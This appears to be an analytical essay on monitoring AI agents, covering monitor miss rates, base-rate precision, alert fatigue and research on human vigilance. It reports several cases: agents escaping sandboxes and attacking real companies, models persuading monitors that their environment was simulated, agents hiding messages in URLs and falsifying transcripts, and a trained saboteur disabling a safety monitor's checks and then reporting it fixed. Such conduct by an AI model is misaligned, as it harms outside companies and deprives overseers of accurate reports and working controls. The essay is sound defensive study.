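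The formula fails partly because a monitor's errors within a run tend to have the same cause. For example, two monitors could each flag an average of 1% of harmful actions, in runs of 100 such actions. Monitor A flags actions at random and catches 63% of the runs. Monitor B flags nothing in 98% of runs because the agent's explanation misleads it. In the other 2%, the explanation fails and Monitor B flags half of the actions, so it catches only 2% of the runs. A test that counted only actions would give the two monitors the same score.

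The same cause can also recur from one run to the next. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, each time with an excuse in its reasoning. In 76% of those harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that whoever it met there was a bot or an actor. The environment was in fact simulated, but Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way on the real internet. A monitor that accepts such excuses could miss nearly all of the harmful runs for the same reason.

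The later stages also reduce the number of flags. Suppose the 19 flags on the Mythos 5 run came from the first stage, and the filter kept each one with an independent probability of 10%. At least one would survive 86% of the time. The filter would reliably lose them all only if it threw out almost everything or made the same mistake about each flag, which is plausible if a second Claude model reads the same persuasive account. If the 19 flags had already passed the filter, they would still have been scattered through a very long run, and staff who read about 50 runs a week would have had limited attention to give them.

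Per-action rates also depend on which actions the developer counts. The Opus 4.7 transcript contains about 2,070 actions, but the model spent the first 1,800 on its intended target and roughly 150 attacking the real company. If the offline monitor flagged half of those 150 and nothing else, it flagged about 75 actions, less than 4% of the run. Mythos 5 had committed to its plan by its 67th action, so nearly all of its run was part of the attack. The offline monitor's rates of 50% for Opus 4.7 and 1% for Mythos 5 are therefore a fair comparison, but they would have looked much closer if Anthropic had divided the Opus 4.7 flags by all the actions in the run.

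A live monitor's catch rate per run can overstate how well it prevents damage. Opus 4.7 had downloaded every user's email address within about 45 actions of finding the company, and it deleted a user's account about 50 actions later. A monitor that denied 55% of actions at random would almost certainly have stopped something during the attack, but it would have had a 45% chance of allowing any one request, such as the deletion. The relevant figure is the denial rate for the few actions that do lasting damage, which Anthropic's overall percentages don't give.

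Consistency can also help a monitor, though. If auto mode had denied Mythos 5's actions at random 66% of the time, the model would have had a 71% chance of getting at least one of three versions of the same action through. But Anthropic often saw auto mode deny similar attempts as well. This consistency makes it harder to get a correctly blocked action through by retrying, but if the monitor wrongly allows an action, seeing it again won't help the monitor catch it.

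### OpenAI's claims about its own monitors

OpenAI has also estimated what its monitors would have done during the Hugging Face incident. In preliminary experiments, it found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The company does not report the percentage, the number of runs, or how often auto-review flags harmless actions. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and the difference matters a lot if one unflagged action is enough to do the damage.

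The claim also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with auto-review running. Some of them had falsified parts of their transcripts to fool a scorer, and if an agent fooled auto-review the same way, the reviewing model might approve a harmless command that never ran.

OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and began exploiting Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have been too late to prevent the escape from the sandbox, but in time to protect Hugging Face if staff had acted on it. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

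Before July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as these evaluations. OpenAI is now extending it and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for behavior including deception, cheating, data theft, attempts to get around safeguards, and sabotage. This scope is broader than the main purpose of Anthropic's offline monitor and should cover reckless agents that mean no harm. A broader scope will normally also produce more false alarms, but OpenAI's report on the incident doesn't give their rate.

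OpenAI says the systems that block dangerous hacking requests from its customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so these systems would have flagged the work whether or not any agent escaped. The same objection applies to Anthropic's cyber classifiers.

### Should the monitor read the chain of thought?

The best reason to show a monitor the chain of thought is that actions can be very hard to interpret without it. OpenAI found agents passing messages to one another inside web addresses. In its example, an agent puts its answer to one test question into an address and asks for the answer to another. In a list of tool calls, that might look like a failed attempt to open a web page. OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one training run for unauthorised communication and found that the overall rate stayed fairly steady during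 training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, became much more common.

Agents can openly reveal a containment failure in their reasoning. Early in its attack, Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, and later that the database held 433 real users. Anyone reading that would have good reason to think the sandbox had failed. For the internal research model, what it wrote in its reasoning was apparently the only sign that containment had failed.

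Current models also need to reason in writing to do anything difficult. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on maths problems without letting them do so. They could solve about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times. A model with that limit would struggle to plan a long attack without leaving some trace in its written reasoning. However, the tests covered maths problems rather than break-ins, and Mythos 5 is more capable than either model.

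The Mythos 5 result conflicts with this evidence. The monitor flagged about fifty times as many actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. Nothing in Anthropic's earlier tests had suggested this would happen. The first-stage monitor caught all 37 of the UK institute's attacks, whether or not testers removed the agent's own turns. Those attacks were simple, and probably few of the agents argued at length that they were doing nothing wrong.

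Another of Anthropic's experiments helps explain how the monitor went wrong. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's tool calls, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but was much less likely to do so after arguing at length that the system wasn't real. A monitor that reads the whole transcript also reads that argument.

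The reasoning a monitor reads may also be insincere. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it was more likely to admit to some if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Tests of its internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

Developers can use the chain of thought without fully trusting it, because an agent's admissions are better evidence than its excuses. If an agent writes that it has reached a real company, that is a reason to examine the run more closely, while a statement that everything is simulated can be checked against the tool results. One simple approach is to run the monitor twice, with and without the chain of thought, and keep the flags from both passes. On Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents. It would also double the cost of monitoring, and the false positive rate could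 be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. The replay covered only harmful runs, so it can't be used to estimate that rate.

Better instructions for monitors might also help. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the real company, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, it conceded every time that it did not. A monitor could check the same two points and reject an agent's belief that it has permission unless something in the prompt supports it. Anthropic has added an offline monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it will soon make its main monitor harder to mislead.

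Training could still make the chain of thought less useful. If a developer rewards a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but it discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward reasoning by accident. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, partly to fix the problem. thezvi objects to relying mainly on reasoning to detect misalignment, because the reasoning may sometimes go unmonitored and a model might be able to infer when. A second reading without the chain of thought would still work on a model that had learned to hide its thoughts, but only if its actions looked suspicious on their own, and the internal research model's actions did not.

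## Rare events, false alarms and alert fatigue

A monitor's false alarm rate matters a great deal because nearly all runs are harmless. If containment failures are rare enough, even a monitor that seldom makes mistakes will raise far more false alarms than true ones, and someone has to review them.

### Why most flags are false

Write π for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. In N runs, the monitor flags Nπd containment failures and N(1 − π)f harmless runs. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives

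precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This applies Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a failure into the probability of a failure given a flag.

Suppose a company's agents complete ten million runs, ten of which include a containment failure. The monitor detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. It catches nine of the ten failures but also flags about 10,000 harmless runs. Precision is 9 out of 10,009, or 0.09%, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged runs for each real failure. Detecting every failure would barely improve precision, since it would add only one true flag. For half the flags to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine harmless runs, a false positive rate of about one in a million.

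The table shows the precision of a monitor with a 90% detection rate. The top two rows use containment failure rates from the UK AI Security Institute's tests and Anthropic's July review, and the bottom row uses the invented rate above.

| Runs with a containment failure | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 23,500 | 0.4% | 4% | 28% | 97% |
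| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

The same monitor could therefore look excellent in a test where many runs go wrong and be close to useless on ordinary traffic. Readers can tell very little from a monitor's precision about how it will perform elsewhere unless the developer also reports the share of test runs that went wrong.

This argument is well known in computer security. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches logs for break-ins. In its example, a small installation produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even if the software detects all of those records, a third of its alarms are false at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% are false at 1 in 1,000.

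Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such software can do more than missed attacks do. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowered precision only from about 66% to 58% at the stricter false positive rate. He expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more attacks. Agents may not follow the same pattern. If a company doubles its runs and the share that go wrong stays the same, precision doesn't change, but the number of false flags doubles.

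When failures are rare, a low failure rate among unflagged runs is also weak evidence that a monitor works. In the example with ten million runs, only one unflagged run in about ten million contains a failure, but 99.9999% of all runs would be clean even with no monitor.

### What a fixed number of reviewers costs

A monitor that scores each run for suspicion needs a threshold above which it raises a flag. If staff can't read all the flags, the simplest response is to raise the threshold. This removes false flags, but it also removes some true ones.

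To see how many, suppose that the scores of harmless runs and of failures both follow bell curves of the same width. Place the curves so that a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90% of failures, as before. Raising the threshold then has these effects on the ten million runs:

| False positive rate | False flags | Failures flagged, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.09% |
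| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 3.5 | 26% |

At a false positive rate of one in a million, fewer than half the flags are now true, because the detection rate has fallen too. To reach 50% precision, this monitor would need a false positive rate of about one in four million, and it would then flag fewer than three of the ten failures.

Suppose the ten million runs are a month's work and staff read about 50 runs a week, as Anthropic's did, so they have time for roughly 200 flags. A threshold that produces about that many would catch six of the ten failures. Reading a random 200 of the 10,009 flags from the looser threshold would catch only 0.2 failures on average. But even with the stricter threshold, the company would miss about 40% of failures because its staff don't have time to read more flags. It could still report a detection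 rate of 90% if it tested the monitor at the looser threshold.

If the number of runs then doubles and the company hires nobody, the monitor has to halve the share of runs it flags. In this model, the detection rate falls from about 61% to 55%. A test of the monitor alone would not reveal the decline, because the monitor has not changed.

Real scores are unlikely to follow such tidy curves. Failures that mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's reasoning did, may score as low as ordinary work, and then no threshold would catch them without also flagging too much ordinary work to review.

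### The alerts that security analysts receive

People have monitored AI agents for only a few years, but companies have long employed analysts to review security alerts. Teams of these analysts, called security operations centres, provide the best available evidence of how people cope when most alerts are false.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from one such centre, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre received about 135,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, or about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks.

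Even that overstates how many separate attacks the alerts revealed. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which appears to be nearly all of the 1,114. The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks that the centre knew about from the four-year period.

The centre had nine staff. In the later period, software handled 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for people. If all nine worked every day of the year and spent only 20 seconds on each alert, they would each need eight and a half hours a day to get through their share.

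For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 staff from seven security operations centres, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measured rate, and that analyst said staff still had to look at every alert. Other participants gave quite different estimates, including one who found 50 real threats in every 200 alerts.

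Many of these "false positives" were correct detections. Analysts distinguished false alarms from what they called benign triggers, in which a rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name was also a database command, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack. In Yang and colleagues' data, benign triggers made up 49% of the later alerts and failed attacks another 27%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which could include attacks that the centre missed.

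The distinction matters for AI agents too. When a cyber classifier flags an assigned hacking exercise, making the classifier better at recognising hacking would not remove the flag. Both the classifier and the person who reads the alert need information about the scope of the exercise.

An earlier interview study, whose findings Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain, found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, perhaps because they did not count benign triggers as false. More recent survey figures suggest that many do. According to Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, more than 60% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, met false positives frequently or very frequently, and the share answering "very frequently" had risen from 13% to 20% in a year. Vectra AI sells detection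 software, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

Analysts can also reach the right verdict without understanding the alert. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre judged six real cases from their own systems. In 83% of answers, they correctly decided whether the alarm was true, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The verdict was therefore right and the explanation wrong or imprecise in at least 44% of answers. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well.

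This is especially worrying for containment failures. An analyst who correctly dismisses a harmless alert for the wrong reason may apply that reason to the next alert and dismiss a real failure. Analysts may also identify a break-in without finding its cause, and so leave the opening in place.

### Overload, distrust and rational neglect

Alert fatigue covers several problems. Analysts may have too many alerts to examine properly. They may have learned from past false alarms not to trust the tool. Or they may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the next alert is not worth their time. These problems often occur together, but they call for different responses.

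Overload is the easiest to see in Yang and colleagues' data. Successful attacks began fairly evenly across the week, but staff discovered the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays, when the full team was back. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The centre works around the clock, but with fewer people at night. In the November 2021 break-in, the alerts began at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker got in, and an analyst cut off the machine at 7:11 a.m. The analysts' opinion of the software presumably doesn't change between Sunday and Monday, so a shortage of staff is the more likely explanation.

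Analysts expressed distrust more strongly in the interviews. They told Alahmadi and colleagues that they started with the tools they considered reliable. One said he could not respect an alarm if its maker would not reveal why it fired. Vendors often described an alarm in one sentence and kept its logic secret, so analysts had to work out what had happened themselves. Some preferred the rules they had written for their own organisation, which produced alarms they could interpret.

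Laboratory research suggests that people adjust their responses quite closely to an alarm's reliability. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews several experiments in which operators were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and obeyed it at roughly those rates. When operators could not check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

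It is usually a mistake to answer alarms only as often as they are right. If 25% of alarms are true and the operator can't tell which, answering a quarter of them means answering only a quarter of the true ones. A monitor that detects 90% of failures would then lead to action on about 23% of them. If a true alarm is serious enough to make any of these alarms worth answering, they are all worth answering, because the operator can't tell them apart.

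An alert is worth reading if its precision, multiplied by the harm that a catch would prevent, exceeds the cost of the analyst's time. With the 0.09% precision calculated above and ten minutes per alert, each catch would take about 185 hours of reading. A company might well consider that worthwhile if the failure were a break-in at another business. But Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close. Dismissing an alert quickly is usually correct and always adds to that count, so neglecting alerts can be rational for an analyst even when it is very harmful to the employer.

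Changing one thing at a time is one way to tell these problems apart. If analysts are overloaded, sending them fewer alerts should help even if the same share are false. If they neglect alerts because they have sensibly calculated that checking them isn't worthwhile, they should respond better as soon as they learn that precision has improved. Distrust would probably last longer, until they had seen the improved alerts turn out to be right.

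Layman and Roden varied how many alarms were false while keeping the total at 50. Their 51 participants, recruited mainly from a university's computing lists and courses, played junior analysts and judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. One group saw 25 false alarms (50%) and the other saw 43 (86%). Participants could consult a guide but did not know how reliable the system was.

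| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision probably comes from the higher share of false alarms rather than from worse judgment. A reviewer who escalates 80% of true alarms and 25% of false ones would have a precision of 76% with 25 alarms of each kind, but 34% with 7 true alarms and 43 false ones. Those figures are very close to the real results, and both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly overall. Bayes' rule applies to human reviewers as well as to monitors, so the senior analysts who receive the escalated alarms face a milder version of the same problem.

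The group with more false alarms spent about 21 seconds on each alarm, compared with 16 seconds in the other group. It also detected fewer of the true alarms on average, 69% against 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only seven true alarms per person in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The extra time is therefore better evidence than the detection rates that false alarms changed how people worked.

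Axelsson had predicted something much worse. Drawing on studies of power stations, mills and ships, he argued that most operators would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false, and that a security officer would learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low. The experiment does not really test this, because it lasted about an hour and participants had to record a decision on every alarm. An analyst who has seen false alarms for months, and can close a case without opening it, may behave quite differently. Rarity can also cause people to miss a target they are trying hard to find, which is a separate problem from losing faith in the alarm.

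### Correct flags that people dismissed

The 2013 data breach at the American retailer Target is a well-known example from ordinary computer security. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection tool. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the tool detected the attackers' malware, and the security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. In the terms used for agents, the system had recorded the event, read the record and flagged it, and the failure came when people had to recognise the flag as real and act on it.

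Anthropic has described a similar problem with training environments, which are the practice tasks a model attempts during training and the software that scores its attempts. Some environments are faulty and let a model earn a high score by cheating. Automated monitors flag possible faults, and a person decides whether each flag is right. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company suspects that such faults contributed to its models' behaviour in the incidents it disclosed in July.

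Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or why, but the rarity of real problems is not a very convincing explanation. During its April freeze on changes to production environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and put them back only after fixing them. If 10% of environments are faulty, and a monitor detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, 67% of its flags will be correct, so reviewers would have no good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

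Overload fits better, because by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Distrust may also have played a part, since the company says it wants to make its monitors more precise. Dismissing a flag may also have been the easier choice. A reviewer who upholds a flag takes an environment out of use and creates work for whoever built it, while a wrong dismissal may never come to light. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help if reviewers were too lenient but will also slow a process that was already falling behind.

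These flags concerned faulty training tasks, not agents that had left their sandboxes, but they are direct evidence that people at an AI developer can see a correct flag and reject it. In a multi-stage monitoring system, testing the monitor would not reveal such mistakes. A company would have to recheck a sample of the dismissed flags.

Users of coding agents are in much the same position as these reviewers. An agent's software asks the user to approve certain actions before the agent takes them, and someone who receives dozens of these requests a day may start approving them without reading. The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of this, because most requests are reasonable and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful user who rejects exactly those ten approves 99%, and a user who reads nothing and approves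 everything approves 100%. A more useful measure is how often users approve the harmful requests, and whether they do so more often after a long series of harmless ones.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a command. The request shows the command, but often not what it will access. If the agent has explained why it needs the command, the user may be persuaded by the same mistaken reasoning that misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

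### What each remedy costs in misses

The most common remedies reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. Each can hide real failures, though some hide many more than others.

Adding a filter that rechecks each flag can work much better than raising the monitor's threshold. In the example with ten million runs, if a filter kept 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, staff would receive about 100 false flags and 8.6 true ones on average. Raising the threshold until the monitor produced 100 false flags would leave only 5.4 true ones. The advantage depends on the filter using information or reasoning that the monitor didn't, because a filter that makes the same mistakes will tend to keep the false flags and discard the true ones that barely passed the monitor's threshold.

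Roelofs and colleagues (2024) describe such a filter, a model that combined many weak signals from existing alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. They report that it detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. If those attacks were a random sample, the filter's true miss rate would probably be below about 0.5%, which is strong evidence that filtering doesn't have to mean missing many attacks. However, the filter could not have caught an attack that none of the original tools had detected, and the 592 presumably include only attacks that somebody had identified.

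*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions. They filter large numbers of poor alerts after detection rules have produced them, when it might be better to write more specific rules.

But making rules more specific can also hide attacks. The usual method is to add an exclusion, which tells a rule to ignore a particular harmless cause of alarms, such as a backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only way to detect a particular technique. The study does not count how many attacks the exclusions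 hid, but it suggests that people rarely recheck exclusions after adding them.

Monitors for AI agents have exclusions too. For example, auto mode was instructed not to block normal hacking exercises, which may explain why it missed the internal research model's attack. It would help if developers who add such instructions recorded why they exist and when somebody should review them.

Grouping related alerts has fewer drawbacks, provided the software keeps the details. The 1,101 alerts from the November 2021 break-in would have been much easier to handle as one case. But the software at the Illinois centre discarded useful information when it combined alerts. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, the software could produce one alert that didn't list them. Yang and colleagues could at first identify only 18,115 targeted addresses from the later period. After matching the alerts to full connection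 logs, they found 69,356. The centre deletes those logs after two years, so nobody could have recovered the missing addresses after that.

Grouping alerts also means one wrong decision can dismiss many true ones. If each of Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company had raised a separate alert, a reviewer would have had four chances to recognise the problem, though probably not independent ones. Grouping them would have left only one chance, but the reviewer might have noticed that the same outside address appeared in every run.

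Ranking alerts by severity discards nothing, but it has the same effect as a threshold when reviewers have time for only the top 200. They miss any real failure ranked lower, so the result depends on how well the ranking separates real failures from other alerts. About a month before the November 2021 break-in, the same attacker had scanned the centre's machines on five days and set off five alerts. Scans made up about 97% of the attempts that the centre blocked, so a ranking by severity would probably have put these five alerts near the bottom.

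Ranking by how unusual the activity was would have worked much better once the attacker was inside. The compromised machine set off 1,100 alerts within four hours, while the average machine set off 0.14 in the same time. But the break-in itself produced no alert, so if the attacker had stayed quiet afterwards, there would have been nothing unusual to rank. An agent that quietly copies a file might be similarly hard to find in a system that puts the noisiest runs first.

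Automatic blocking doesn't need a person to read each flag, so the operator can keep a looser threshold and block nine of the ten failures in the example instead of six. But it also interrupts about 10,000 harmless runs. At the Illinois centre, automatic blocking spared staff about 6.5 million alerts over the later period, but roughly 39% of the alerts it handled came from benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies.

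People who rely on the interrupted work may then turn the blocking off. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but its security staff had disabled that feature. Anthropic switches off its cyber classifiers during hacking evaluations for a similar reason. A threshold loose enough to catch nearly everything may therefore fail, because staff may disable the monitor to stop the interruptions.

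Blocking can also leave no one with a reason to investigate. When Yang and colleagues looked for the most persistent attacker in the blocked traffic, they found an address that had been active on 573 days. It belonged to a scanner that a member of the centre's staff had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. The scanner did no harm, but an agent that kept testing the same weak point in its sandbox could go unnoticed in the same way, with every attempt blocked until one succeeded. Anthropic's live monitor for cyber evaluations reduces this risk because it also alerts a person. Each false positive then interrupts a run and takes up some of a reviewer's time, so the monitor has to be much more precise than one that only blocks.

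## How well people find rare events when reading logs

A person who has plenty of time and trusts the monitor can still miss a containment failure when reading a log. Two likely reasons, which psychologists have studied for decades, are that attention fades during a long watch and that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured how attention fades in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after radar operators had been missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over two hours, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the **vigilance decrement**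 and have long disagreed about whether it happens because watching is dull or because it is tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued that watching is tiring in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008).

The **low-prevalence effect** is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered, overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

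Experts also miss more targets in their normal work when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so the cancers were no easier to see, though the radiologists may have been more careful because they knew the later session was a test.

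The experiment closest to reading logs is probably Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which people worked through a simulated inbox. They caught a smaller share of the malicious emails when 1% of messages were malicious than when 20% were.

Other researchers have found the effect with skin lesions, road hazards and moving displays. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly stubborn and notes that even trained airport screeners are susceptible. The size of the effect varies a lot. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of pictures or fewer, and baggage screeners have missed as many as 95%. Rarity is unlikely to explain all of the 95% figure, which is far higher than the miss rates in the laboratory experiments.

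### Raising the bar or giving up early

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report one, which psychologists call a shift in the decision criterion. Another is that they stop looking sooner because nearly every search finds nothing.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, makes the idea of a shifted criterion exact. It uses the same pair of bell curves as the earlier example of a monitor's threshold, with the strength of the viewer's impression in place of the monitor's score. If the viewer starts with 7% misses and 7% false alarms, the centres of the two curves must be about 2.95 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold has these effects:

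| Viewer's threshold | Targets missed | Harmless pictures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest total errors at 50% prevalence | 7% | 7% |
| High enough to miss 30% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Fewest total errors at 1% prevalence | 53% | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence, someone who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would therefore miss more than half of the targets. There are 99 harmless pictures for every target, so avoiding false alarms does more to reduce the total number of mistakes. In this model, missing 30% of targets would be the right choice for someone who thought a miss was about six times as bad as a false alarm. The original threshold would be right only if a miss were 99 times as bad. Missing a break-in at another company might well be that much worse than wasting an hour of an analyst's time, so a log reader who behaves like the volunteers probably requires too much evidence before raising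 an alarm.

There is also good evidence that people stop searching early. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that when tools were rare, people gave up on a picture in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect of rarity, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Forcing slower responses did not improve detection. This suggests that early stopping is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because people who have to wait before answering may not spend the time searching. The only method that improved detection was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

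Both explanations still have supporters, and there are others. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies to examine criterion shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed the misses mainly to inattention. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected hasty key presses. The effect largely disappeared when they let people correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

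### What changes when the target is in a transcript

A log reader can reread a passage or search for a word, so hasty key presses should matter little. The vigilance decrement should also be weaker, because a transcript remains available, unlike Mackworth's double jump, which lasted only a moment. The decrement is a bigger concern for someone who watches an agent work and approves its commands as they come.

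However, stopping early is probably a bigger problem with transcripts than with pictures. At ten seconds an action, reading the whole Mythos 5 run would take more than five hours, and reading 50 such runs a week would occupy six full-time staff. Most runs are shorter, but reviewers still have to skim and decide when they have seen enough. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company so late in its run that a reviewer who carefully read the first 85% of the transcript and then stopped would have missed the attack.

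A monitor that marks the suspicious passage would largely solve the problem of finding it, but the reader still has to judge the passage correctly. This may be harder with text than with images such as mammograms, because a transcript can include the agent's own argument that its actions are harmless. Mythos 5's transcript, for example, contained a long argument that its surroundings were simulated. A reviewer who already expects a false alarm may be easily persuaded by such an argument.

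Monitors also change how rare failures are among the runs people read. For a reviewer who sees only flagged runs, the prevalence of failures equals the monitor's precision. At the 0.09% precision of the earlier ten-million-run example, real failures are rarer than cancer in most of the mammogram research. If a good filter raises the precision to 8%, the reviewer has fewer runs to read and will probably also miss a smaller share of the failures in them. A filter could therefore help more than the drop in flags suggests, provided it doesn't discard too many real failures.

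The average precision can still mislead when reviewers are looking for several things at once. In an experiment with multiple targets, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that the rarer a target was, the more often people missed it and the longer they took to respond to it. A reviewer who sees agents cheat on tests every day but break out of a sandbox once a year may become very good at spotting cheating while remaining poor at spotting breakouts.

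### One auditor, five models and two hours

Anthropic has tested how well a person can find misconduct in transcripts, but the person had to identify which models were misbehaving, not which runs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. In one transcript, an engineer asks one of these models to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The model makes two of the monitor's functions return empty lists, so they no longer check for deception or self-preservation, and reports the problem as fixed.

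The researchers added two benign models and ran Petri, an automated auditing agent, on all five. Petri used about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job before real releases, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, though the benign models had also raised some red flags.

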